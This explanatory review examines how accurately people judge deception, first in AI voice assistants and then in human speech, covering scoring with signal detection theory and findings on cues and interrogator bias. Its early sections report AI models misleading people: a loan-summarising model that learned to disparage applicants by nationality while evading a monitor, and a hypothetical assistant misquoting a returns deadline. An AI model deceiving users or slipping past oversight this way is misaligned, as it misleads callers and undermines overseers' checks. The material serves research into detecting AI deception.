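# How well people judge deception in AI speech, and whether their errors can be corrected

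## What does it mean to judge deception in AI speech, and how is the judgement scored?

Deception detection is the study of how well people tell honest statements from deceptive ones. Psychologists built the field by studying how people judge other people, usually from short recordings. The same question now applies to AI systems, which answer customer calls, give advice and argue for positions aloud. Callers have to decide whether to believe the answers they hear. Raters, whom companies pay to judge AI outputs for testing or training, face the same decision, as do the people responsible for oversight, who check a system's behaviour and have the power to correct, reject or stop it.

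AI speech is the spoken output of an AI system, and developers produce it in two ways. In one, a language model (a program that generates text) writes the words and a synthetic voice reads them out. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) describe the usual stages of speech synthesis in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. The software turns the text into phonetic symbols, an acoustic model turns those into a description of the sound, and a vocoder turns the description into an audio waveform. To make a voice clone, which imitates a particular person, the developer also supplies a numerical profile of that person's voice. Some systems need only a few seconds of recording to create this profile.

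The other way is for a speech model to generate audio directly, without a written script, so that it produces the words and the prosody (pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pauses) together. The tone may then create part of a misleading impression. A transcript would lose that part, so an investigator looking for deception needs the audio as well as the text, whereas they can examine a read-out script as text alone.

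### One phone call, three judgements

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer calls on day 20 to return a coat, and the voice assistant says the limit was 14 days. The customer keeps the coat.

A listener could ask whether the voice is synthetic, which depends on how the sound was produced, or whether the statement is false, which the shop's written policy settles. A listener could also ask whether the system is deceiving, and neither the sound nor the policy is enough to answer that. Deception means causing a false belief by design or because it serves the speaker's goal, rather than by innocent error. An AI system's goal may come from its training or its instructions.

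The answers can vary independently. If a human clerk misremembers the deadline, the voice is natural and the statement is false, but there is no deception. The assistant could also mislead the caller with a true sentence. Someone on day 20 who hears "most customers send things back within 14 days" might think it was too late.

The assistant's wrong deadline could have several causes. It may have used an outdated copy of the policy. The language model may have hallucinated, producing a plausible deadline with no basis. The shop may have instructed the system to quote 14 days for expensive goods. Or the developer may have rewarded the system in training for calls that ended without a refund, and its answers drifted towards short deadlines without anyone asking for that. The caller hears the same sentence in every case. The outdated policy and the hallucination are errors, while the shop's instruction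 makes the answer deceptive. The reward-trained assistant is harder to classify, and researchers disagree about it.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes, hallucinations, and known falsehoods stated without intent to deceive. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its appearance alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, and only this last kind of deception counts as strategic.

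The reward-trained assistant might be closer to the dog. Smith and colleagues discuss a real model of this sort, trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. Smith and colleagues guess that this was a reflex rather than a plan, but they think further investigation is needed to tell.

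One way to investigate is to vary what the listener knows. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a tester could have some callers mention that they have the returns policy open. An assistant that quotes 14 days only to callers who cannot check would look much more like the poker player.

Other researchers define deception without requiring intention. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, even if causing false beliefs is not its goal. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), similarly looks at whether the system's signals lead the receiver into false beliefs and actions that benefit the system. The reward-trained assistant deceives by these standards, and also by the definition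 above, which lets the goal come from training. That seems right for a caller, who loses the refund whether or not anything in the system resembles a plan. The narrower definition suits a different worry. Smith and colleagues reason that developers can measure and train away a bad habit with ordinary methods, but a system that deceives strategically might work around those methods.

### Labelling deception when nobody can observe an intention

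To score how well listeners judge deception, researchers need to know beforehand which clips are deceptive. They can't observe intentions directly, so they mostly infer deception from a contradiction.

The statement may contradict information the system was given. If the shop's instructions contain the 30-day policy and the assistant answers 14, it at least had the truth available. MASK, a set of tests for honesty in language models, includes items like this. In one that Smith and colleagues gave to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a possible security breach. The model assured the President that everything was secure, which MASK would label dishonest. But it also wrote stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice, which looks more like writing a scene than trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked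 several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that they were unrealistic.

A researcher can also compare the answer with the system's other answers. If the assistant gives a deadline of 30 days in a neutral setting but 14 on the call, something about the call changed the answer. In a test described by Smith and colleagues, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon. If the model picks a wrong option, though it answers correctly without the threat, the test labels it deceptive. Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, frequently picked a wrong option and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a liar would be unlikely to reveal. A new context can also change what a model takes to be true, which makes the comparison harder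 to interpret. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ask a model, alongside its answer, how likely that answer is to be correct and, separately, how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. When answers were deceptive, the models tended to rate their readiness to defend them above their belief in them, though Asad and colleagues caution that these self-reports do not directly establish an inner state. To decide which answers were deceptive, they had another model read the question, the written-out reasoning and the answer. A wrong answer alone did not count as deception, and where the evidence was thin the label was "not deceptive".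 Written reasoning is often the best evidence available, since a model sometimes states its plan outright. But as Smith and colleagues point out, anyone who relies on it alone will label all deception that the model doesn't write out as "benign".

Finally, the contradiction may be between the facts and what the listener ends up believing. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures this as "belief misalignment". This measure would catch the true but misleading sentence about most customers. It would also catch the outdated policy, because an honest mistake misleads the caller just as much, so telling the two apart requires separate evidence about why the system answered as it did.

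### Hits, false alarms and what accuracy hides

Suppose, in an invented test, that the labels are settled and a rater listens to 100 clips of a voice assistant. Twenty of the clips are deceptive, so the base rate is 20%. The rater flags 10 of the 20 deceptive clips and 16 of the 80 honest ones.

The hit rate is the share of deceptive clips that the rater flags, here 10/20 or 0.50. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest clips that the rater flags, here 16/80 or 0.20. Accuracy is the share of all clips that the rater judges correctly. Here the rater flagged 10 deceptive clips and passed 64 honest ones, so accuracy is 74/100 or 0.74. A rater who called every clip honest would score higher, at 0.80.

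Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. The idea is that each clip leaves the rater with an impression of how suspicious it sounds. Deceptive clips sound more suspicious on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how suspicious a clip must sound before the rater flags it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, give the formulas for lie detection:

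d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.20 becomes about −0.84. For the invented rater, d′ = 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84, and c = −[0 + (−0.84)]/2 = 0.42. A rater with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of clip apart. A positive c means that the rater leans towards "honest" and needs more than a neutral amount of suspicion to flag a clip.

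Papers treat the sign of c inconsistently. Wright and colleagues print the formula above but describe a negative value as a truth bias, which is backwards. Their judges had an average c of −0.086 and called only 46.7% of statements true, so the negative value reflected a slight lean towards "lie". *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes the sign correctly. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* counts a "truthful" answer to a truthful video as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the invented rater would score −0.42.

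Here is how the rater compares with some other imaginary judges of the same 100 clips.

| Judge | Deceptive clips flagged (of 20) | Honest clips flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater | 10 | 16 | 74% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Same sensitivity, no leaning | about 13 | about 27 | 66% | 0.84 | 0 |
| Flags a fifth of clips at random | 4 | 16 | 68% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Calls everything honest | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined | undefined |

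The judge who flags at random is more accurate than the unbiased judge who can hear a difference. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the highest accuracy a judge with a d′ of 0.84 can reach on these clips is just under 81%, and reaching it requires missing about 18 of the 20 deceptive clips. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge can detect deception, and someone who picks raters by accuracy may well pick those who never flag a clip.

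Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of clips that are deceptive. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the rater would score 65% if half the clips were deceptive and 77% if a tenth were. But fewer of the rater's flags would be correct as deception became rarer, falling from about 71% in the half-deceptive set to 38% in the original set and 22% if a tenth of the clips were deceptive.

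Percent correct is still a decent guide to who detects lies better when an experiment uses equal numbers of lies and truths. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgements, found that percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. Most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, including most of those behind the familiar average of 54% correct, but a voice assistant in everyday use does not produce them in equal numbers.

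The same reanalysis found that raw and signal-detection estimates of bias diverge, as they do for the invented rater. Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants, and lie bias is the opposite. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) explains that the traditional way to measure them is to count the answers and compare them with the base rate. By that method the rater has a lie bias, with 26 flags for 20 deceptive clips, yet the criterion shows a lean towards "honest". Both calculations are correct, because honest clips outnumber deceptive ones four to one and so even a cautious rater produces many false alarms. A positive c is not always a fault, since a judge who knows that deception is rare has good reason to demand more evidence.

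d′ cannot be calculated for a judge who never flags a clip, because z(0) is minus infinity, and this happens often enough to matter when each judge hears few clips. A common correction, which *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* uses, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. Zloteanu and Vuorre warn that such corrections bias d′. Applied separately to the deceptive and honest clips in the invented example, this one would give the judge who called everything honest a d′ of about 0.52, only because there are 20 deceptive clips and 80 honest ones. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend fitting one statistical model to all judges and speakers together. This also accounts for speakers who sound dishonest whatever they say, which matters if every clip in a test uses the same synthetic voice.

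The arithmetic works for all three judgements if the researcher scores each one separately, because a listener could have a high d′ for detecting synthetic voices and a d′ near zero for detecting deception. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, for instance, applies d′ to telling true information from misinformation, which is a judgement about falsehood that leaves out the speaker's motive.

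Calibration is the match between what a judge reports and what is true. Asad and colleagues apply the term to stated confidence. If a rater is well calibrated in this sense, about 70% of the clips they call deceptive with 70% confidence are deceptive. The term also applies to reported rates. The invented rater's flags would put the assistant's deception rate at 26%, when the true rate is 20%. Only 10 of the 26 flags are correct, so a rater who felt 80% sure of each one would be badly overconfident, though this would not change d′.

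## How well do people detect lies when they listen to other people?

In a standard lie-detection experiment, researchers record people telling lies and truths, then play the recordings to strangers, who judge which are which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines the results of these experiments in a meta-analysis, and researchers still use its average accuracy as their starting point. The meta-analysis covers 206 documents, about a third of them unpublished, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. It excludes judges who had training, a polygraph or any other aid, or who already knew the speaker. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages of just under a minute each.

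On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. The gap reflects a truth bias, since judges called about 56% of statements true although most experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. Mean sensitivity (d′) was 0.24, less than a third of the 0.84 that the invented rater achieved when flagging clips of a voice assistant.

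This performance looks less poor when compared with other findings in social psychology. Bond and DePaulo also found that people's judgements of truths and lies differed on average by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects studied in that field. People do detect some difference between truths and lies, but too little to help much with any single statement.

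Average accuracy also varied little between studies. It ranged from 31% in one group of judges to 73% in another, but results varied most where there were few judgements. After Bond and DePaulo corrected for sampling error, the standard deviation between studies was only 4.5 percentage points. The share of statements that judges called true varied more, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths, so most of the extra catches came from a greater readiness to say "lie".

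### Sound, pictures and transcripts

Bond and DePaulo found 50 studies that compared lie detection across media. Judges who watched silent video were less accurate than those who watched with sound (by 0.44 standard deviations), only listened (0.37) or read a transcript (0.28). Accuracy did not differ reliably between audio, audiovisual recordings and transcripts, so a speaker's voice probably adds little that people can use beyond the words.

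Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), in *Video killed the radio star?*, used recordings with much more at stake. They collected 20 televised appeals for a missing relative, half of them by people who had murdered that relative. They assigned 231 students to watch the full video, watch it without sound, listen to the sound alone or read a transcript. The students judged 52.5% of the appeals correctly, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats.

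Among the students, readers believed the appeals more often than listeners did. Readers recognised 63% of the honest appeals and 45% of the deceptive ones, while listeners recognised about 53% of each. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, because in the few earlier experiments that Bond and DePaulo could compare, judges found transcripts less truthful than audiovisual recordings. Across their whole collection, judges called 59% of audio-only messages true and 56% of audiovisual ones, but comparisons within single studies did not confirm a difference.

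In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) found that hearing, reading or watching a statement made no significant difference to how accurately people judged it or how credible it seemed. They recorded 14 people, each describing one real and one invented bad experience, such as an accident or a crime. Each of 246 participants then judged eight statements as audio, transcripts or audiovisual recordings. The researchers had expected video to distract participants from the words.

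The table gives the percentage of correct judgements in each medium. For Bogaard and colleagues, it averages the scores for truths and lies.

| Source | Transcript | Audio only | Audiovisual | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo, averages across studies | – | 53.0 | 54.0 | 50.5 |
| Evanoff and colleagues | 54.1 | 52.8 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Bogaard and colleagues | 49.1 | 50.0 | 47.4 | – |

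Participants in the 2026 experiment recognised 59% of truths and 38% of lies, and did no better than guessing in any medium. On a ten-point credibility scale, they rated lies 6.05 on average and truths 5.95. Because they showed no skill at detecting lies, the experiment was a poor test of whether pictures impair that skill. With only about 650 judgements per medium, chance could also produce a gap of two or three points. Bogaard and colleagues add that their recordings, which averaged 95 seconds, may have been too short for visual distractions to build up.

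### Gifted judges and professional ones

A few people score high in almost any lie-detection study, but luck alone would produce some of those scores. If each of 41 judges had a 54% chance of being right about each of 16 messages, about three of them would get 12 or more right. Those three would probably do worse on a new set of messages. Bond and DePaulo similarly regard random variation as the most plausible explanation for the detection rates of about 70% that researchers occasionally report.

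They returned to the question in 2008 with a meta-analysis of individual differences. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, meta-analyses reliably find very small differences in accuracy between people. People do differ in how readily they believe others. The same paper cites large replication studies in which more trusting people showed a stronger truth bias but were no more accurate.

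Professionals who deal with liars at work are not much better at detecting lies than other people. Bond and DePaulo's data include 2,842 "experts", among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and job interviewers. In 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same messages, the experts were no more accurate, and the small difference favoured the non-experts. Across all the studies, experts were right 54.5% of the time and other judges 53.3%, but most of this gap disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies. Experts were also less trusting, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for other judges.

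Knowing more about lying seems to help only a little. Bogaard and colleagues asked participants whether liars' statements show more or less of 17 features, such as detail and contradictions. On average, their answers matched the research on only 5.5 of the 17. Participants who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at spotting lies.

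A recent study, *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, found that autistic and non-autistic participants both believed about 70% of the truths they judged. But autistic participants believed 74% of the lies, compared with 56% for non-autistic participants. The autistic participants therefore seem to have been worse at telling lies from truths, rather than more trusting in general. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.036) and each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

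### Why people lean towards belief

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the truth bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest, often without considering that they might be lying. This presumption makes conversation efficient and is usually right, because most people rarely lie and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. But it also makes people easy to fool when someone does lie. People abandon the presumption when something makes them suspicious, though they may still judge incorrectly.

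If Levine is right, experiments probably understate how trusting people are, because asking "lie or truth?" raises a possibility that listeners may never consider in ordinary conversation. Bond and DePaulo make the same point about their figure of 56% "true" answers, since people in the laboratory have to judge statements that they might otherwise accept without reflection.

Levine also thinks accuracy is so consistently just above 50% because a small proportion of people usually give themselves away when they lie, while most lie well enough that their manner doesn't reveal it. Some speakers seem more honest than others, but for most of them this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth.

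Some invented numbers illustrate how Levine's explanation could work. Suppose 13% of liars give themselves away completely, and judges cannot read anyone else, so they call 39% of the other speakers' statements lies whether or not they are true. The judges would then catch the 13% plus 39% of the remaining liars, or 47% of all lies, and would believe 61% of truths. These are Bond and DePaulo's averages. A slight ability to read every liar would produce the same averages, so the match doesn't prove Levine's explanation.

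A rival account, the adaptive lie detector, treats the truth bias as a sensible guess. When speakers' behaviour offers few clues, judges rely on what they know about the situation, and in most situations people tell the truth. Judges who expect lies should therefore lean towards disbelief. Experimenters have tested this by telling judges that most speakers in a given setting would lie, or that most would be honest. Judges leaned towards what they had been told when the speakers' behaviour offered few clues, and used that information less or not at all when the behaviour was more revealing.

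This supports the idea that people use context, but it doesn't rule out a truth default. Judges in these experiments know they are meant to spot lies, whereas Levine's theory is largely about listeners who have no such task. The scepticism of professionals also fits both accounts. Police officers may be making a reasonable guess about the people they meet, or their work may have given them enough reasons for suspicion to override the default.

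Alternatively, listeners may assess the statement, but by a test that most lies pass. In four experiments, *The Source of the Truth Bias* set out to test the idea that people believe by reflex and become more sceptical once they have time to think. Across three of the experiments, the time available did not explain the fall in "true" answers, and neither did the communication channel in the one experiment that varied it. The fourth experiment supported a different explanation, that judges believe statements that seem internally consistent, a test that a liar with a coherent story would easily pass.

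Bond and DePaulo propose that people hold a double standard about lying, excusing their own lies as minor and practical but thinking of other liars as anxious and ashamed. Most liars feel little anxiety or shame, so they don't match the stereotype and judges believe them. People are also reluctant to accuse anyone they have dealt with of lying, because the accusation is serious. The meta-analysis fits this last idea, since people judged their conversation partners to be more truthful than onlookers judged them to be. But Bond and DePaulo don't claim to have tested the double standard itself, and a truth default would also predict that people trust their conversation partners.

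### What happens when lies are rare

Levine calls the gap between people's accuracy for truths and their accuracy for lies the veracity effect. He and Hee Sun Park, who first had the idea, used it to put the influence of the base rate into a formula:

accuracy = (accuracy for truths × share of truths) + (accuracy for lies × share of lies)

By Bond and DePaulo's figures, people correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If half the statements are lies, overall accuracy is (0.61 × 0.5) + (0.47 × 0.5), or 54%. If only 5% are lies, it is (0.61 × 0.95) + (0.47 × 0.05), or about 60%.

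When only 5% of statements are lies, the judges' accusations are almost uninformative. Out of 1,000 statements, 50 of them lies, the judges would flag about 24 of the lies and 370 of the truths. Only about 6% of the flagged statements would be lies, compared with 5% of all statements and about 4% of those the judges believed. A listener who believed everything would be right 95% of the time, which helps explain why Levine considers a presumption of honesty adaptive.

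The formula assumes that the share of lies doesn't affect how often judges believe true statements or false ones. Levine and his colleagues tested it in 2006 and found that accuracy changed in a straight line with the share of lies, as the formula predicts. The assumption is less safe outside the laboratory. Bond and DePaulo point out that people have some idea of where lying is common and may adjust their suspicion, while liars who can choose when to lie should prefer trusting targets.

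In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, 343 of the 384 groups of judges heard equal numbers of lies and truths. Levine and Serota (2025), in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, reanalysed the data using truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of this even split. With a different mix of lies and truths, a listener of the same ability could score anywhere from 47%, if every statement were a lie, to 61%, if every statement were true.

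### Serious lies and better-informed judges

Critics object that most lies in these experiments are trivial. A student who tells a harmless lie for course credit has little reason to feel nervous, so there may be nothing for a judge to notice. Bond and DePaulo tested this with 20 studies that varied how much the speakers wanted to be believed. Judges were better at telling the motivated speakers' lies from their truths, by 0.17 standard deviations. But across the whole collection of studies, accuracy was 53.4% for unmotivated speakers and 53.9% for motivated ones, and the difference disappeared after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other features of the studies.

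Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest speakers seemed. Judges called 57% of unmotivated speakers' statements true but only 53% of motivated speakers' statements. Motivated speakers seemed less honest whether or not they were lying. The effect appeared when judges could see the speaker but not in audio-only studies, which suggests that people with a lot at stake may look dishonest without sounding dishonest.

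The murderers' appeals are harder for the critics to explain, since few lies have higher stakes and the students still scored 52.5%. However, those clips lasted only 17 seconds on average and nobody questioned the speakers. Evanoff and colleagues cite some better results with police officers. In one study, officers who watched videotaped interviews of real suspects judged about 65% of truths and lies correctly, and a meta-analysis of 31 police groups in eight countries put their accuracy for high-stakes lies at 67%. In another study, police judged high-stakes lies no better than chance. The better results may reflect what officers know about suspects and interviews, or what suspects reveal over a longer exchange, so they do not show that high stakes alone make lies easy to hear.

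The complaint that judges are too passive is stronger, although simply talking to the speaker does not seem to help. In experiments that compared conversation partners with onlookers, the partners were more trusting but not significantly more accurate. Previous exposure to the same speaker raised accuracy modestly, from 52% to 56%. Judges were also slightly more accurate when speakers had no time to prepare.

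Laboratory judges mostly lack information. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that judges in experiments must decide immediately, don't know the speaker's motives and can't check anything. In everyday life, people usually discover a lie later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts it. A standard experiment excludes both, which Markowitz and Levine (2026) describe in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* as the two best ways to detect deception.

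Knowledge of the situation can also help people detect lies at the time. *Content in context improves deception detection accuracy*, a 2010 study by J. P. Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw, found that judges did better when they could compare a statement with relevant background knowledge. Structured statement analysis and strategic interviewing can also raise accuracy to around 70%, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

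## Which biases distort lie detection and interviewing?

People may be bad at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues, such as a speaker looking away, and overlook better ones. Or lies may affect what people say and how they say it so little that even a well-informed judge would do badly. Training can correct mistaken beliefs about cues, but it can't help people detect differences that don't exist.

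Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people judge something they can't observe directly, as a doctor does when estimating from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. Listeners infer lies from cues such as pauses, missing details or a nervous tone. Each cue has two correlations, one with actual lying and one with being judged a liar. For the number of details in a statement, these are −0.20 and −0.37. Liars tend to give fewer details, and listeners tend to mistrust sparse accounts, but the second tendency is stronger.

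To combine many cues, a researcher fits one equation that predicts from them who is lying, and another that predicts whom the judges will call a liar. If the errors of the two equations are unrelated, then:

accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgements) × G

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgements and the truth, not the percentage correct. R(lying) measures how well the cues predict actual lying, and R(judgements) measures how well the same cues predict what judges decide. G, the matching index, is the correlation between these two sets of predictions. It would be 1 if judges weighted the cues in the same pattern that predicts lying, and near 0 if they relied on irrelevant cues.

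### Wrong cues or weak cues?

Hartwig and Bond gathered data on 153 groups of speakers and calculated how 66 cues related to judgements of deception. Seeming incompetent had the strongest link with being judged a liar (r = 0.59). The link was nearly as strong for seeming ambivalent, as when parts of a statement don't fit together (0.49). It was much weaker for eye contact (−0.15), although people usually mention shifty eyes when researchers ask how to spot a liar. In a survey of 58 countries, a link between gaze and lying was the most common belief in 51. People seem to be wrong about how they judge liars, as well as about liars themselves.

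Hartwig and Bond then compared these figures with the cues' links to actual lying, which Bella DePaulo and colleagues had compiled in 2003. Across the 57 cues with data on both, the two sets of correlations tended to rise and fall together (r = 0.59). But the cues were only weakly linked to lying, with an average strength of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for their link to being judged a liar. Judges gave 22 cues significantly more weight than they deserved, but there was no evidence that they mistook a sign of honesty for a sign of lying. In 25 groups where researchers had measured both kinds of link on the same speakers, the average correlation between the two was higher, at 0.72, though it ranged from −0.68 to 0.97.

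With the averages filled in, the lens equation reads:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.93 means judges' use of cues matches the real pattern very closely. Perfect matching would raise accuracy only to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other subjects, cues predict what people are judging with an average correlation of 0.80. If lies were that predictable, accuracy would reach about 0.47 without any change in the judges. Hartwig and Bond therefore attribute most of the failure to weak cues rather than false beliefs.

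However, they had to infer G by dividing the average accuracy from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis by two figures from other sets of studies. They also assumed that the errors of the two equations were unrelated. If the errors have the small correlations found in other fields, G is between 0.73 and 0.86. Even if G is 0.73, perfect matching would raise accuracy to only about 0.27, so the conclusion still holds.

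Although the cues people use match the actual signs of lying well on average, people may be wrong to rely on how competent a speaker seems. Seeming incompetent is the best predictor of being called a liar, but competence had almost no correlation with actual lying (−0.02), based on only three studies with 90 speakers. People may also rate speakers as less competent after deciding that they are lying, which would explain some of the link between perceived incompetence and being judged a liar.

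### Which voices people trust

Chen, Levitan and colleagues (2020), in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust*, looked for these mismatches in speech alone. They used 122 hours of interviews from Columbia University between 340 people, some of them native speakers of American English and some of Mandarin, who all spoke English. Each person answered 24 biographical questions, such as "What is your father's job?", and lied on a random half of them. The researchers paid speakers when their lies were believed and interviewers when they caught a lie.

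Chen and colleagues turned the recordings into an online game called LieCatcher. A rater read a question, heard one answer to the end, and then pressed "Truth" or "Lie". Half the answers in each game were lies, and raters heard no follow-up questions. Three raters judged each of the 5,340 answers, with 431 raters taking part.

The judges were right 49.93% of the time, and only 50.75% when all three agreed. They agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In 70% of cases, at least two of the three believed the answer, which fits the usual truth bias.

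The table compares some of the features that influenced raters with those that distinguished lies from truths in the recordings.

| Feature of the answer | Raters' response | What it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Filled pauses, such as "um" | Mistrusted | Lies |
| Hedges, such as "sort of" | Mistrusted | Lies |
| Longer, more specific answers | Mistrusted | Lies |
| Vivid, descriptive words | Trusted | Truths |
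| Delay before the first real word | Mistrusted | Nothing reliable |
| Fast speech | Trusted | Nothing reliable |
| High average loudness | Trusted | Nothing reliable |
| High peak pitch, widely varying pitch | Trusted | Lies |
| Words of certainty, such as "always" | No clear effect | Truths |

Of the 31 features that influenced raters, 20 were valid cues. Only 3 of the 11 prosodic ones were valid, so people seem to interpret words better than tone. The liars' longer answers go against earlier research, in which liars said less. Perhaps these speakers had to elaborate to make an invented biography convincing, whereas an honest answer could be brief.

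The results for pitch seem to conflict with Hartwig and Bond, who found no cue that judges took as a sign of lying when it was a sign of honesty, or the reverse. But Chen and colleagues report whether each difference is statistically significant, not how large it is, and with thousands of answers a very small difference can be significant. Misreading pitch may therefore have reduced the raters' accuracy only slightly.

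The weak-cue explanation also fits the performance of the team's software, which used features of this kind. It was better at predicting which answers raters would trust (66.1%) than which answers were lies (55.5%). These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the trust task used only answers on which all three raters agreed and the team did not tune the software to detect lies. Their earlier software, which had more data and tuning, scored 69.8% for lies.

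In a game that balanced the clips by native language, raters also trusted 73.5% of answers from native English speakers and 66.6% of those from native Mandarin speakers. Accent may explain the difference, though fluency and wording could also have contributed.

Almost half of the raters said they had judged by prosody and 31% by delays, but none of the 19 strategies they reported was associated with better accuracy. Raters who listened for pauses believed about 3 percentage points fewer answers but were no more accurate. Those who judged by the speaker's confidence were 2.8 points less accurate, although one such result among 19 could be due to chance.

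The lies that fooled people were shorter, louder and faster than the lies they detected, and had fewer filled pauses. A developer can give a synthetic voice all of these qualities regardless of the words.

### Investigators who expect guilt

Police interviewers often learn to look for behaviour that research has found uninformative. The Reid technique, the most influential method in the United States, begins with an interview to establish whether a suspect is lying. Investigators ask 15 to 20 "behavior-provoking questions" and watch for signs such as slouching and looking away. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* that research does not support this approach.

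Promoters of the Reid technique have claimed that trained investigators can detect deception with 85% accuracy, according to Kassin's *On the Psychology of Confessions* (2005). The paper also describes a 1999 experiment in which Kassin and Christina Fong randomly assigned students to receive training in the technique or none, then showed them suspects who had or had not committed a mock crime. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained students, more confident and more inclined to see guilt.

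Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, repeated the test with 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 trained students and 20 untrained students. Each watched eight men deny a crime that four of them had committed. The investigators were no better than the students at telling who was lying, but they were more confident. Meissner and Kassin found that training and experience affected only the criterion, making people readier to answer "deceptive", a tendency they called investigator bias. A reanalysis of six earlier studies, which Kassin summarises in his 2005 review, found the same tendency.

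A guilty suspect who denies a crime is lying, so these experiments could not show whether investigators expect lies or expect guilt. Confessions separate the two, because anyone who believes a confession is judging the speaker both truthful and guilty. For *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recorded male prisoners in Massachusetts confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. They played five true and five false confessions, each from a different man, to 61 students and 57 investigators.

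| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| Judgements correct | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| Average confidence (1–10) | 6.21 | 7.35 |

The investigators believed more false confessions than the students did, so their bias was towards guilt rather than seeing lies. They were also worse at telling true confessions from false ones, which goes beyond the 2002 result. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 0.43 for the students and −0.09 for the investigators.

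People who only heard the confessions scored 59.3%, compared with 47.8% for those who watched them. Most earlier comparisons found no advantage for sound alone. Everyone judged the same ten men, so a few misleading faces could explain the difference.

Half the confessions in the experiment were false, which is probably far more than police encounter, so investigators may have good reason to believe confessions in their work. Kassin and colleagues therefore showed the videos to 20 new investigators and 21 students, and told them that exactly half the confessions were true. Investigators now believed 51.5% of them, compared with 65.4% in the first experiment. Their accuracy was still only 48.5%, and they remained more confident than the students. Among investigators who watched video in the two experiments, belief in false confessions fell from 73.6% to 53.0%, but belief in true ones also fell,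 from 57.9% to 50.0%. Knowing the base rate corrected investigators' lean towards guilt, but they still could not reliably tell true confessions from false ones.

The cause of that tendency is less certain. In the first experiment, investigators with more years of service believed more false confessions (r = 0.37), and so did those with special training (r = 0.27). But people who choose such work or training may already differ from their colleagues. The 1999 experiment avoided this problem for training by assigning it at random, although its trainees were students who received only a condensed course.

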